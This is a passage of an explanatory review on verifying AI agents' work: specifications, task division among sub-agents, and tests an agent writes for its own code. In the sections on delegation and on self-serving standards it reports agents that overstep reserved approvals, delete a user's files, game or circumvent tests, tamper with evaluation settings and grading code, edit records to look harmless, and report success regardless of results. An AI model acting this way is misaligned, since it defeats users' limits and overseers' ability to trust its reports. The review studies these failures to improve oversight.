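For the 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed verification more often when the models didn't see the requirement. The verifier proved 341 of 1,500 specifications written from the code alone, 277 written from the code and the requirement, and 139 written from the requirement and the function's signature.

For example, one problem asks for the number of cells in a rhombus that grows by a layer at each step. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the program's formula, 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, adding 4(*n* − 1) cells each time. The two definitions agree, but the verifier couldn't prove this because the proof needs induction, so the specification that followed the requirement more closely failed. A team that chooses specifications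 by their pass rate will therefore tend to choose copies of the code.

Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary language and then judges whether it meets the requirement. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong programs, was 0.79 across the three models. The best formal method scored 0.27, which is worse than guessing, but that score is misleadingly low because the reported error rates match a scoring rule under which rejecting a wrong program counted as a success only if the specification was also faithful. Counting only passes and failures on the full set gives the basic formal method about 0.53 to 0.61, still well below HoarePrompt. The verifier rejected most of the right programs as well as most of the wrong ones.

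### What other studies found

A specification can be weak even when the code is correct. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed verification. Most came from six language models and a few from older tools that don't use AI. Of the full set, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they accepted any output. Only 35.6% both held for most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. The share without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompts, at 2.6% for one family and 35.7% for another.

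In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and returns other characters unchanged. The verified specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a method that turned *a* into *Q* would satisfy it. The specification also excluded the plus sign as an input, although the method handles that character correctly. The verifier detected neither the weak output requirement nor the overly strict input restriction.

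Some researchers measure completeness by putting small faults into the program instead of altering its output. This specification scored 0.36 by that method, compared with 0.09 for an empty one and 0.94 for an exact one. The scores rank the three correctly but don't show which part of a specification to repair. Testing inputs and outputs separately does show this, and coding agents given that feedback wrote adequate specifications for more tasks.

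Models do better when they work from the requirement alone and can test their drafts. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 contest problems with no existing program to copy, and let them run the verifier on sample tests and revise their drafts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8% of the tasks. Other leading models solved 51 to 58%, and open models solved 21 to 26%. The absence of faulty code may explain some of the difference from Wang's results, but the models, languages and tools also differed.

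Agents often failed to write a correct specification for problems they could solve with a correct program. This can happen because a specification has to accept every right answer and reject everything else, while a program has to produce only one right answer. The tests included "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break rivals' programs, which exposed faults that the official tests missed. An AI judge that read the specifications missed 26% of the failures.

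Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, partly disagree about weak specifications. They tested six models on 164 problems, and every specification that accepted all the right outputs also rejected all the altered ones. It probably helped that the problems were easy and came with correct code. The check was also lenient, because when a language model judged that a specification rejected an altered output, they accepted that judgment without trying to prove it. The best model passed on only 28% of the problems, but this mostly reflects how hard the proofs were, since only 30% of expert-written specifications passed the tests with right outputs.

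Ambiguity in ordinary language is another source of error. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three older models 303 C functions, with the intended behaviour described either in words or formally. The models kept or strengthened that behaviour in 83% of cases when it was described in words and 97% when it was described formally. The researchers often disagreed about whether a specification matched the words (kappa of 0.38), which they attributed to ambiguous descriptions. A program can't reliably check a specification against a description whose meaning experts dispute.

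#### Linking tests to requirements

The most successful method in these studies splits the request into individual requirements and records which one each test covers. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the example of finding the most frequent element in a list. The list must not be empty, the result must be at least as frequent as any other element, and a rule must settle ties. If the specification accepts the wrong element in a tie, the failed test identifies the tie rule as the problem, and the model repairs only that part.

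They compared several versions of the method on VERINA, a benchmark with tests that the models hadn't seen. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| The model judges and revises its own draft | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| The model revises after failed tests | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| Each test is linked to its requirements | 81.0 | 48.9 |
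| The same, with extra tests meant to break the draft | 86.6 | 50.3 |

Self-review made the weaker model worse, and so did test results that weren't linked to a requirement. These results, like Wang's repair rounds, suggest that a test failure helps a model only if the model is told what the failure means. Another AI-written program supplied the expected answers for the method's own tests, so the same misreading could still enter both the tests and the specification.

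#### Faults in the checks themselves

Human reference specifications also contain mistakes. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a benchmark problem about the area of a triangle. Because of a misplaced condition, the reference restricted the answer only when the base was zero, so it accepted an area of 999 for a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3. Scoring the machine-written specification by its similarity to this reference would have penalised it for correctly requiring an area of 3.

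Nair and colleagues also built a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in the tests, even though its precondition excluded every required input. It scored perfectly when only outputs were checked. They wrote this case deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake. In their runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 76% of the recorded failures in the tests of behaviour involved an error in the testing software, so a failed check, like a failed proof, isn't enough to show that a specification is wrong.

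Specifications in ordinary language need a different kind of check. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had an AI system write a specification from a finished coding session at Meta. A second agent rebuilt the software from the specification alone, and the researchers compared its version with the original using tests, separate behavioural conditions and an AI judge. Across 72 projects, the rebuilt software scored 5.06 out of 6, or 5.74 after revisions to the specification. In one example, a rebuild from the developer's own summary scored only 0.5, partly because the summary didn't distinguish a failed read from a failed deletion.

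This is good evidence that a specification describes the software in enough detail to rebuild it, but weaker evidence that the software is what the developer wanted. If the developer overlooked a mistake in the original, an accurate specification could lead the second agent to repeat it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann (2025) makes a strong case in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, verified proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. People therefore don't have to trust the model or read the proof.

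*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes the largest demonstration. In a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. Earlier projects of this kind took years of expert work; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

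One of the results is a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than ordinary testing, but the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or uses of the library that the test programs leave out. It also doesn't show that the library's answers are right.

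The intent gap is unusually small for this property because almost everyone wants software not to crash with a memory error, and nobody has to interpret a vague request to know that. The property also stays the same whatever the library does, so a model has less opportunity to copy a bug into it. But the test programs and the size limit are also part of the specification, and whoever sets them decides how much the proof covers.

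The manager's refund rule is specific to the shop. A proof that the payment program never has a memory error doesn't cover that rule, and would still hold if the program paid €600 for two lamps without approval.

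## What can be lost when an AI system divides a task into parts?

Agents can complete every part of a divided task exactly as instructed and still get the whole task wrong. An agent given a large request often acts as an orchestrator, splitting the request into subtasks and writing instructions for other agents, called sub-agents. Those instructions are also task specifications, and they can omit a condition that was in the original request.

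### When a division is correct

A division is correct if any work that meets all the parts' specifications must also meet the original. With *S* for the original specification, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ for the parts, ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies":

*S*₁ ∧ *S*₂ ∧ … ∧ *S*ₙ ⇒ *S*

This time, the agent handling the claim for two broken €300 lamps assigns each lamp to a separate sub-agent and copies the manager's approval rule into both sets of instructions. Each sub-agent checks the order, examines the evidence, pays €300 and notifies the customer.

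| Specification | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp 1 | approval if the refund for lamp 1 exceeds €500 | met |
| Lamp 2 | approval if the refund for lamp 2 exceeds €500 | met |
| Original | approval if the customer's refund exceeds €500 | broken |

The shop has paid €600 and no manager has seen the claim. The agent copied the rule correctly, but dividing the task changed what "refund" refers to. Conformance checking would give both runs a perfect score. The fault can be found only by a check that combines the two payments.

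A reviewer can test a division before any agent starts work by looking for a case in which every part succeeds but the whole fails. Two lamps at €300 are such a case. This test only protects against accepting bad work. A division that required the manager's approval for every refund would pass, but the manager would have to review even €5 claims.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) proves that its subtasks, run in parallel, reconstruct the original team task, but that task is already a formal machine of states and events, whereas the manager's instruction is a sentence. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but unsafe together, so testing sub-agents one at a time can't in general establish that the team is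 safe.

### How conditions get lost

Limits on totals are the easiest to lose. If part *k* costs *c*ₖ and the budget is *B*, the requirement is *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*, which can't be checked from one part's cost alone. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, using an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing system that each respected its own constraints. Running them one after another broke a shared limit for 51% of 2,728 travel requests. Many of those requests had budgets too small for any plan, but the figure was still 20.7% among budgeted requests with a feasible plan.

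Dividing the limit in advance doesn't solve the problem. When Dev and colleagues reserved a fixed share of the budget for attractions, 40 to 53% of budgeted requests went over a limit, depending on the share. Giving every type of cost its own safety margin prevented overspending but produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% for a single margin on the total. The shop would face the same trade-off if it lowered the limit to €250 per lamp. That would catch the €600 refund, but also a claim for €260 and €10, which totals only €270.

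Dev and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 orchestrate the same three capabilities. The models had the rule, which allowed at most a 10% chance of overspending, but still released plans that exceeded this limit in 15 to 30% of cases. Nearly all of these plans were close to the limit, and their median chance of overspending was 10.3%.

Dividing a task can also leave no sub-agent responsible for checking a condition. Suppose the agent divides the refund by step, so that one sub-agent assesses the damage, another pays and a third writes to the customer. The shop must not refund a lamp that it already refunded last month, but checking past payments is not part of assessing damage or paying an approved amount, so each sub-agent can reasonably leave that check to another.

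Parts also rely on guesses about each other. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of lecture slides, describes six agents that each built a rate limiter, a component that decides whether a client may make another request. Each request uses some tokens from the client's balance. The specification didn't cover a request that needs more tokens than the balance can ever hold. Five of the six versions returned a wait time, so the calling program would schedule a retry that could never succeed. This agreement might have reassured a reviewer, but the five agents had only made the same guess.

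A correct result from one part of a task may still be unusable in the next. In the social media tasks of *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, agents sometimes submitted a successful script's output unchanged and had it rejected. Most rejections concerned requirements about past sources or the current load on an audience. The rejection rate for such submissions rose from 3.4% at the smallest workload to 16.5% at the largest.

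Context is lost because a sub-agent usually sees only what the orchestrator gives it. In the typical arrangement described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), sub-agents cannot see the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026) therefore require every sub-agent prompt to be self-contained, but an orchestrator can follow this rule only if it recognises which details matter. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a customer-records task. A legal specialist approved a discount exception with a 7% cap on renewal increases and at most 12 months of price protection. The coordinator received these terms but never passed them to the agent that kept the customer's record.

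Finally, one part can change something that another depends on. If the first lamp's sub-agent closes the order after paying, the second lamp's sub-agent may reject a valid claim because the order is closed. The tensor network project gives parallel sub-agents separate files to edit, but nothing enforces this convention. The damage can also reach beyond the task. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

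### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who verify software have a standard method for this problem, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract with an assumption *A*, which describes what its surroundings must provide, and a guarantee *G*, which describes what the component must then do. To show that the components together meet the original specification, a verifier has to establish that:

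- each component delivers its guarantee whenever its assumption holds
- every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a known fact about the outside world
- the guarantees together imply the original specification

A division of the lamp claim that passes this test could look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Assess (one per lamp) | the order record is correct | reports the amount due for its lamp and pays nothing |
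| Approve | an amount has arrived for every lamp in the claim | adds up the total and, if it exceeds €500, obtains the manager's decision on it |
| Pay | the total and any decision come from Approve, and no other part pays | pays the total once, and only if it is at most €500 or the manager approved it |

Assess guarantees that it pays nothing, which supports Pay's assumption. The orchestrator still has to ensure that an amount arrives for every lamp. If an amount is missing, Approve's total is too low and the limit fails again.

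Circular assumptions can cause a required step to be missed. For example, each lamp's sub-agent might guarantee an approved refund on the assumption that the other will obtain the approval. The two contracts then appear to support each other, but nobody asks the manager. Sound methods let parts rely on each other only under extra conditions, such as requiring each to rely on what the other has already done.

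Besides the goal, subtask instructions would therefore have to state what the sub-agent may assume, what it must deliver, what it may change, and what it should do if an assumption is false. The UT Austin slides suggest a similar list for software interfaces: valid inputs, possible results, state changes, timing and order. They recommend that an agent search for unclear cases and a person decide the ones that callers would notice.

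Researchers have begun to adapt contracts to agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees to stay within the authorised limit. *Lean4Agent* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each step and checks whether they fit together across the whole workflow. This tests the division of the task but assumes that the model can carry out each step, so it doesn't show whether the model will do so.

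That assumption is much weaker for a language model than for a conventional program. If each of 20 sub-agents independently meets its guarantee 99% of the time, at least one fails in about 18% of runs. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their declared plans, especially long ones, when no software enforces them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls adapting contracts to such unpredictable components an open challenge and finds no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents.

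### What happens when agents instruct other agents

The best-known study of failures in agent teams is Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts read about 150 traces and developed a classification of 14 failure modes, called MAST. A language model then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven systems. The model's labels agreed well with the experts' (kappa of 0.77). The shares below add up the paper's figures for the individual modes:

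| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), breaking task requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination | 32% | acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

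Other papers often call the first category "specification". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, gives 41.77% for specification and 36.94% for coordination. These figures are based on just over 200 traces, so they probably come from an earlier version of the data. Neither set of figures shows that bad specifications cause over 40% of failures. Repeated steps and unrecognised completion make up 28 of the 44 percentage points, and an agent can repeat itself even when its instructions are good.

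The failure modes closest to a faulty handoff are acting on a wrong assumption, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which together account for less than 10% of failures. But MAST may understate such losses, because its traces come mostly from GPT-4-generation models working on coding, mathematics and general benchmark tasks, which rarely contain anything like an approval limit. One experiment supports checking the whole as well as the parts. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the high-level objective to ChatDev, a team of coding agents, its success rate rose by 15.6%.

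In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that should be ideal for division, such as finding the release years of five unrelated books. They compared a single agent that searched the web with an orchestrator that had to delegate each item to a sub-agent with the same search tool. For older facts, both systems averaged 77% accuracy. For facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator system scored 66%.

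One cause was that orchestrators added details to the subtasks. When asked about the 2026 book *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of the song with that title. The sub-agent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, which was wrong for the book. Sub-agents also returned only their final answers, which might not mention that a web page had failed to load. The results varied by model, and the smallest, Qwen3-30B, usually did better with mandatory delegation. All four models are at least a generation old, so the effect may be a different size in newer models.

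Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on lost conditions. Each of their 600 office tasks includes actions that the user has reserved for later approval. In one, the user asks for a batch of supplier payments to be checked and prepared, with nothing paid until the user approves. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it. The figures below are averages over five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks with all required steps completed |
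|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Agents working as peers | 0.7% | 86% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 99% |

Hierarchies of agents completed more of the work but overstepped the user's limits more often. In more than 70% of the runs that lost a limit, the limit disappeared or weakened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and exposed agents to more tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase in overstepping.

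A cautious sub-agent can hide a bad division of the task. In teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI judge found the limit missing or weakened in 44.7% of runs, yet the hierarchies carried out reserved actions in only 1% of tasks. When Sol led hierarchies of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano sub-agents, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9%, a risk that testing Sol alone would not have revealed.

The results also depended on where the system stored the limit. Checking each action against the user's original request reduced violations for every model configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a list of permissions down the hierarchy instead lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points, because agents along the way removed permissions that later steps needed.

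### The earlier hope for division

Some AI safety researchers hoped that dividing tasks would make oversight easier. The research organisation Ought developed factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break complex thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei presented iterated amplification, a training method based on a similar idea. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. This might let people supervise a system whose full answers they could not check.

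The method relies on a trusted person, or a model trained to imitate one, to divide the question. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program did this for five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned to solve them with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used a related method to summarise books. A fixed procedure cut each book into sections, and a model summarised the sections and then the summaries. About 5% of the results matched the quality of human summaries, but many read more like lists of events, perhaps because the importance of a scene often depends on the rest of the book.

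Neither experiment tested whether a model can choose a good division. When the supervised system chooses the division, checking small parts may falsely reassure people, since both €300 refunds pass. People can still benefit from a division if they first check it against the original request. The manager would only have to read two short subtasks to notice that neither one includes adding up the claim.

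## What does a passed check prove when one system wrote both the standard and the work?

A passed check shows that the work agrees with the standard. When one system wrote both, they may agree because both contain the same mistake. If the refund agent applies the manager's €500 limit to each item and its tests do the same, the tests pass, but they don't show the manager whether the agent follows the shop's actual rule.

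### How much a pass is worth

A check is informative only to the extent that the work could fail to meet the standard. One way to measure this is to compare the pass rates of wrong and correct work. If the two rates are equal, a pass doesn't change the probability that the work contains a mistake.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of requests, and independent tests catch 90% of the misreadings. Then 1% of requests end in wrong work that passes. Now suppose the agent writes the tests itself, and they share its misreading four times in five. Those misreadings all pass, and the tests catch 90% of the others:

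10% × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 8.2%

The result depends heavily on how many misreadings the tests share. The last column below assumes that right work always passes.

| Misreadings the tests share | Requests ending in wrong work that passes | Wrong work among all passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| one in five | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| half | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| four in five | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| all | 10.0% | 10.0% |

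Before any testing, a reviewer should expect 10% of the work to be wrong. A pass on the agent's own tests lowers that only to 8.4%. Better tests hardly help, because even tests that caught every misreading they didn't share would still pass wrong work on 8% of requests. Adding a second set of tests based on the same misreading can't get below 8% either, whereas adding a second independent set would lower the figure from 1% to 0.1%.

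In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from ordinary-language specifications for 291 tasks. The checks missed the violation on 18 to 35% of the tasks and rejected correct work on 15 to 27%, so both passed and failed checks can be wrong. Full independence is also rare among people. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together.

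### What agents' tests reveal about their own code

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The agents' own tests therefore passed in about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the faulty ones, so a pass was very weak evidence that the code was correct.

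To find out whether the hidden tests checked for things that nobody had asked for, the first author inspected 60 false passes in which the agent's tests had covered every acceptance criterion. In 34 cases, the specifications explicitly stated the requirement that the code failed. In another 12, the requirement followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14, it followed from the existing code. Most of the fault therefore lay with the agents, whose tests could cover a requirement and still check for the wrong answer.

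Failed tests didn't help much either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

A pass can be stronger evidence if other people wrote some of the tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent ran the project's test file for the relevant code, 72% of the patches that passed also passed the hidden tests. When it ran only a script it had written itself, 60% did, though only 5% of runs were of this kind.

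Unnoticed mistakes also damage later work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests from real software projects, with each request building on the code from the last. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed. They completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains, and a request that followed an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often. Chain completion rose to 59% when agents received a message from outside, stating only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work.

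### How often the tests contain the bug

Agents often write tests with the finished code in view. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines how this affects the tests, using 318 faulty methods from open-source Java projects and the developers' later corrections. The researchers asked 11 models, mostly from 2025, to write tests. A test that passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one requires the faulty behaviour. For example, one faulty method for comparing text wrongly reported a difference when the same text was stored in two types of object, and a model that saw this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

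When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests treated the buggy behaviour as correct and 2.98% caught the bug. When they saw the corrected code, those figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. Most tests did neither, because they never tested the behaviour that differed between the two versions. An agent's tests therefore usually miss a bug without treating it as correct, but the check passes either way.

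Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty code with a description that the model had written from it. These are the average numbers of methods, out of 318, with at least one test of each kind:

| What the model saw | A test asserted the bug | A test caught the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and the description | 61 | 52 |
| The description only | 48 | 73 |
| Neither | 29 | 55 |

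Without the description or the faulty code, the models could still see the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding code, and they caught more bugs than when they saw the faulty code. Adding the description helped little unless the faulty code was removed. A stronger model isn't necessarily safer, because the models that caught the most bugs when shown correct code also tended to assert the most bugs as correct behavior when shown faulty code.

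### Can a fresh session or another model restore independence?

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) directly tested the effect of a fresh session on five smaller models. When a model received a task, produced a faulty program and then wrote tests in the same conversation, the tests caught 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone caught 25%. All five models improved, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

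The fresh conversation helped because it left out the code. When the researchers added the code to it, most of the advantage disappeared, even with the task description included. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't make up for the code being there.

Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem, since it was above 95% in both arrangements. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found only a weak relationship between coverage and catching the bug when the tests came from faulty code.

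Konstantinou and colleagues selected faults that were hard to expose, so such tests probably catch more than 25% of ordinary ones. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) suggests one reason the tests missed the rest. Even when models had a written specification and inputs that triggered the fault, their tests caught at most about 30% of faults. A test with the right input can still miss the fault if it expects the wrong output. Starting a fresh session doesn't prevent this, because the same model may misread the same sentence again.

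Sion and April compared a fresh session with a different model in a preregistered study. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications, and the researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| The same model in a fresh session, which later also read the code | 95.4% |
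| GPT-5.5, which later also read the code | 85.1% |

The 95.4% isn't due only to the fresh session, because those testers also received altered programs that their first tests had missed and could add tests for them. GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity but used only about half as much text, and the study tried only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that using a different model is useless.

The builder also got every program right, so the study included no cases of a shared misreading. The fresh session did better by testing behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but not tested. For example, repeating a payment request mustn't charge the same user twice, even from a new session.

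Reviewing finished work is harder. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 2,180 implementations written by the same ten models, half of which were wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests but were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the three stricter ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. A different model can therefore miss the author's mistake even if it wouldn't have made the same one.

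A separate standard can make the work worse if the standard is poor. In Tao, Peng and colleagues' *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent wrote tests without seeing the repair, and another repaired the code but could not change the tests. The repair agent, based on a small Qwen model, fixed 61.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without these tests. It fixed 57.3% with tests from the same base model and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 22.2% of the base model's tests both failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair.

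After training for both roles, the pair of Qwen agents reached 72.6%, though the trained repair agent reached 68.3% without the tests. Tao and colleagues caution that separating the agents limits what each one sees and can change but doesn't make their errors statistically independent.

### When the standard moves

Suppose the refund agent plans C, E, A, P, N for a €620 claim. The manager doesn't answer, so the agent changes the plan to C, E, P, N, notes that approval is unavailable, and pays. Trace alignment gives the run a fitness of 0.89 against the original plan and 1.00 against the latest one. If a reviewer judges adherence by the latest plan, an agent that rewrites its plan always conforms.

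Revising a plan is often legitimate, and some kinds of plan depend on it. Oota and colleagues didn't score the runs in which software enforced the plan, because the software guaranteed the order of the steps. That is reasonable for a fixed plan, but when the software replaces the remaining steps after each result, the guaranteed order doesn't show that the run kept every safeguard in the original plan.

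In Yu, Li and colleagues' *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests before the code and can change either one after a failure, for up to ten rounds. A failed test can therefore lead to better code or to a weaker test. In these experiments the tests generally improved. More of them passed when run on a correct reference program, and they caught more planted faults. An ordinary user has no reference program and can't tell from the final pass whether the tests got better or worse.

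The remedy is to check each revision against the original request. With *R* for the request and *P*ₖ for the plan after revision *k*, the requirement is:

*P*ₖ ⇒ *R*, for every *k*

If a reviewer compares each version of the plan only with the one before, small changes can add up unnoticed. "A manager's approval" could become "a supervisor's approval" and then "a message to the supervisor". The reviewer therefore needs the original request and every version of the plan, with a record of when each took effect.

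Sion and April propose a "verification contract" that lists what somebody must demonstrate before release. An agent may draft it, but a person approves it before any code is written, and unclear points remain open questions. The builder sees examples of failures but not the tests. Their experiment didn't use these contracts, so the idea is untested. In their manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), Calvanese, Casciani and other process management and AI researchers similarly want agents to choose their actions within a "frame" of goals and constraints set for the whole system. A refund agent could then look at the evidence before looking at the order, but it couldn't remove the approval step.

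This makes the agent less flexible. Somebody has to check the revisions, and the work may have to wait. If the original request is wrong or out of date, the agent would have to ask permission even for a sensible exception, such as skipping the photographs when the courier has reported a crash. Checking only revisions that affect a condition in the request would reduce the delay, but somebody still has to recognise which revisions those are.

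Fixed tests can also block good work. In Sion and April's study, the 95.4% group's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. The main cause was a fault in the software that ran the tests, but fixing it would still have left eight runs blocked. In *ExecCritic*, the repair agent can't alter a test it considers wrong, but it can submit its work despite failing the test, so a reviewer can still see the disagreement.

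### Honest error and self-serving standards

A system can misread a task the same way in both the standard and the work without having any aims of its own. It could also shape the standard to suit an aim, such as getting a high score. A reviewer can check a sample of past work to estimate how often the tests repeat unintentional mistakes, but that estimate would be a poor guide to a system that weakens a test just where its work would fail. A fresh session of the same model might not help either, because it could have the same aim.

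Some behaviour is hard to place in either category. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that coding agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the requested software library unused or missing. The work passed the tests without fulfilling the request, but that alone doesn't show that the agents intended to mislead.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The software returned errors for badly formed requests but not for violations of company policy. An agent in such a system could pay a refund without approval and receive no error.

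Published evaluations contain clearer cases of agents interfering with checks or records. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Sion and April, found that agents frequently modified or circumvented tests that conflicted with the specification. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which agents took 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless after someone challenged it. OpenAI reported that five of its agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

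Researchers disagree about what such behaviour means. In the Scientific American article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute connects it with AI systems' long-known tendency to find unintended shortcuts, and says that talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes the repeated use of unauthorised routes very seriously, partly because it appears in several companies' models. The institute that ran the tests had disabled safety filters and allowed internet access, so its figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but they do show that a reviewer can't assume every false pass is an honest mistake.

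### What self-written tests can support

Self-written tests can still make the work better. Yu and colleagues tested their method on 455 function-writing tasks in existing projects, and compared it with an ordinary coding agent, mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Ordinary agent | Tests first, then revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 59.3% |

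These scores came from the projects' hidden tests, so the improvement is real, not just better agreement between the agent's tests and its code. But the method also adds repeated rounds of running and revising. In a simpler experiment on other problems, the researchers only asked the models to write tests before the code, and this beat the best alternative prompt by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. That suggests writing tests first accounts for only part of the larger gain.

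Other evidence is less favourable. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on problems they failed to solve as on those they solved. Asking the agents for more or fewer tests made no significant difference. The agents used many of the tests to observe what the program did, without firmly specifying what it should do.

Self-written tests can be evidence that a program runs and does what the agent intended in the cases tested. They can also help protect correct work from later mistakes. In Sion and April's study, the builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults, which were small changes to correct programs, much like the errors a later edit might introduce.

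Passed checks are evidence that the work meets the standard the agent wrote, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent understood the request. The shop's agent could write 100 tests of the per-item limit and pass them all even if it had misunderstood what the shop asked for.

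## Can an AI system turn its past runs into reliable procedures?

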